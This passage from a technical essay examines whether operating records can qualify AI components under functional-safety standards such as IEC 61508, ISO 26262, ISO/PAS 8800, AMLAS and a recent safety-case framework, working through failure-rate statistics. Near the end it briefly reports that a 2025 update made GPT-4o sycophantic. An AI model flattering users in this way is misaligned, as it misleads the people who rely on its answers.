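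Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, according to its catalogue entry. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft. The scope of Part 1 includes processes, methods, techniques and architectures, but does not mention operating history.

This matters most for class II AI, which the draft third edition of IEC 61508 allows only if developers also meet TS 22440. Because TS 22440 is unfinished, developers do not yet know whether a good operating record will help them. If the new IEC 61508 appears in early 2027 as expected, TS 22440 may still be unfinished.

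### Road vehicles

Carmakers have had their own AI safety document, ISO/PAS 8800, since 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which committees can issue faster than a full standard. Clause 6.1 explains how to apply ISO 26262 when developing AI systems (ISO, 2024). According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates battery charge, the developer first decides which parts of ISO 26262 still apply and which need tailoring. The model itself falls under ISO/PAS 8800.

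Where the developer draws this line affects proven-in-use claims because ISO 26262 sets the rules for them. Those rules could still cover the conventional software around the network. Applying them to the network itself would be harder, since a trained model can miss a pedestrian without any programming error or broken part. For cars with cameras, lidar or radar, the case study adds ISO 21448, which deals with such insufficiencies.

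ISO is expanding the specification into a series, whose first part will define vocabulary and concepts. A separate project, led jointly by Chinese and US experts, aims to set numerical targets. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report on the Chinese state website China.org.cn, quotes Li Bo of the Chinese automotive standards institute on the project's approach. Under this approach, autonomous driving may have at most one incident in 10,000 operating hours, and developers must divide this allowance among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

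This is 1,000 times the incident rate that ISO 26262 allows for a proven-in-use claim at ASIL A, its lowest grade, so "incident" presumably includes much milder events. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence takes 30,000 hours without an incident, which 1,000 cars driven an hour a day would accumulate in 30 days. If ten subsystems share the allowance equally, each needs 300,000 hours, which would take the same cars 300 days, and some of the subsystems will probably have received an update by then.

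### Qualifying a trained network by its record

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) includes an early proposal to apply proven in use to machine learning. It compares proven in use with four other approaches: an external safety monitor, three or more independent networks, an assessed training process and a measured dangerous failure rate. Of the five, it credits only proven in use with assuring both the development process and the output.

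Morikawa and Matsubara accept proven-in-use claims because many safety standards already do. This is a weak argument, because those standards accept them under conditions that a neural network might not meet. Morikawa and Matsubara do keep the conditions strict. The software binary and the microprocessor must stay identical, and the operating record must be long, for example a year or more. However, one unit running continuously for a year accumulates only 8,760 hours. Even the upper end of the SIL 1 band requires 300,000 failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or about 34 units running for a year.

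They rate each approach from 0 to 3 on development work, hardware cost, difficulty and the work needed after retraining, with lower scores better. Proven in use gets 1, 0, 1 and 3. It gets the 3 because it does not allow retraining at all, which they acknowledge can stop a component from improving quickly. Its total of 5 ties with the measured failure rate for the best score. They nevertheless prefer the measured rate and the assessed training process, which both allow retraining if the team repeats the evaluation.

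For the measured rate, they take a formula from a technical specification on safety sensors. The probability P of a safe output has to satisfy

P > 1 − L/D

where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. At SIL 3, L is 10⁻⁷. With four demands an hour, at most 1 output in 40 million may be dangerous, which matches the figure they give for SIL 3.

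Their example is a network that measures distance and whose errors follow a normal distribution. A team could estimate the spread from a modest sample and calculate how often large errors occur. But such large errors are more than five standard deviations from the average, where the team would have almost no data to test whether the distribution is still normal. Without assuming a normal distribution, the team would need about 120 million independent measurements with no dangerous error. Using a measured rate avoids the ban on retraining but requires either a great deal of data or an assumption that is hard to check.

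Morikawa and Matsubara place a proven-in-use assessment a year or more after the product's release, so the product needs a way to enter use before it qualifies. One way is to start it in a less critical role. Schäbe and Braband's typical cases for proven in use include products that were certified for a lower integrity level and are later wanted for a higher one. The hydrogen forecaster could run at level D with its weights frozen, and its owner could later use its operating record to argue for a larger role.

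However, if the forecaster predicts a dangerous concentration and the operators stop the leak, the record would not show whether the prediction was right. The owner would need to compare forecasts with sensor readings from before anyone intervened, and disable online learning while the record accumulated.

### Field data in the AMLAS method

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It can combine operating experience with tests, analysis and design evidence, and need not treat any of them as sufficient. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a widely applied safety case method for machine learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. AMLAS is mainly for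 models trained offline on labelled examples, such as a network that recognises road signs, rather than for large language models.

Field data are first used in the last stage, deployment. Before deploying the model, developers record their assumptions about its hardware, software and inputs. Online monitoring checks whether the running model meets its safety requirements, and the system has to switch to another component or mode if the risk makes this necessary. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that could make the requirements unsuitable. Developers repeat the deployment stage whenever they update the component.

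During clinical deployment of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, staff found a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. Such cases would have been recorded as successes in a simple count of correct classifications. The discovery led the team to reconsider its hazard analysis.

AMLAS therefore uses experience to find mistakes in the safety case and does not require a particular number of failure-free hours. Its verification results cannot replace that number, because the verifiers deliberately choose difficult inputs, such as signs in fog or poor light, so their test data do not match the operational profile. A model that fails 5% of these tests might fail far less often on the road.

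The method also addresses changes in configuration. In the road-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights with less precision. The developers repeat the verification on the car's hardware because the compressed model may behave differently from the one they tested.

### Recent, authentic and traceable records

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a newer framework for language models in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments and found that at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring in operation. Their framework includes operating logs, drift reports and performance after deployment as a type of evidence, and they ask in section 4.5 that these data be recent, authentic and traceable to system versions.

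Traceability corresponds to the condition that the item stays unchanged. Authenticity matters because the company making the claim usually keeps the log. Lee and colleagues envisage government bodies or accredited third parties checking the evidence, and a registry where oversight bodies can compare safety cases. A long record can be weak on recency because its oldest data may describe users and tasks that are no longer typical.

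The framework also asks for all evidence to be representative, which partly addresses the need to match environments. It sets no minimum amount of use for operating data and does not require an estimate of how many failures went unnoticed. A log could meet all three criteria for field data and still miss most of the dangerous failures.

In one case study, a government pilot replaced one of the two people who score tenders with GPT-4o. The safety case uses no operating history. Nobody knows the correct score for a tender, so the safety case compares the disagreement rate between the AI and a person with the rate between two people. On 200 synthetic tenders, the rates were 2.8% and 3.0%. Both are below the chosen limit of 5%, but the difference between them amounts to less than half a tender, which is no evidence that the AI is better. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy if both reviewers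 make the same mistake.

### When a clean record becomes the argument

Most of the safety cases for frontier AI that Lee and colleagues describe rely on tests. One uses capability evaluations to support the claim that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. Another uses threat models, attacks by testers and incident response plans to support the claim that safeguards prevent misuse. Relying on tests makes sense for claims about misuse, since a year of ordinary conversations contains few serious attempts to build a cyberweapon. A proposal for "dynamic" safety cases comes closer to using operating history, because it links claims to live measurements and prompts a revision when the measurements change.

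Lee and colleagues also illustrate an argument that relies directly on a clean record. In their example, a company has used two earlier versions of a language model safely for over a year. The new version does at least as well on safety benchmarks, so the company infers that it is also safe. The table compares this example with Route 2S and the two proposals above.

| | Route 2S | Morikawa and Matsubara | Lee and colleagues' criteria for field data | Their example of an updated model |
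|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Specified functions and a documented configuration | Identical binary and chip | Records traceable to versions | New version relies on its predecessors' record |
| Environment | Same or sufficiently close, with differences analysed and tested | As in existing standards | Representative evidence | "In production", with no comparison of uses |
| Amount of use | Enough to support the failure rate for the SIL | A year or more, plus the standards' numerical criteria | No minimum | Over a year, with no count of tasks |
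| Failures | Adequate system for collecting failure data | Recorded history | Authentic, recent records | "Used safely", with no account of how anyone checked |
| After a change | Impact analysis, and a quantitative argument for combining versions | No retraining | Safety case revalidated | Benchmark comparison |

Lee and colleagues offer the example to illustrate inductive reasoning, not as a complete safety case, and they warn that such reasoning depends on how representative the tests are. But the benchmark limits how much the old record can contribute. Suppose the earlier versions completed a million tasks a day for a year and every dangerous failure would have been noticed. A clean record would then support an upper limit of about 1 dangerous failure in 120 million tasks. If the new version passes 10,000 representative safety tests without a dangerous failure, those tests alone support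 an upper limit of only about 1 in 3,300. The company needs another reason to believe that the new version inherited the much lower rate, because an update can introduce new problems, as when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic after 11 months of public use.

Another example from Lee and colleagues is the argument that a diagnostic tool is safe because a similar one has worked in hospitals for two years. The tools have the same model architecture and data checks, and differ only in their interface. Two models with the same architecture can still have different weights and therefore different faults, even though the similarities make this argument sound more convincing. The hazard in the prostate cancer system came from its tissue map, so a tool that displays the same results differently could also create a hazard that never appeared in the first tool's two years of hospital use.
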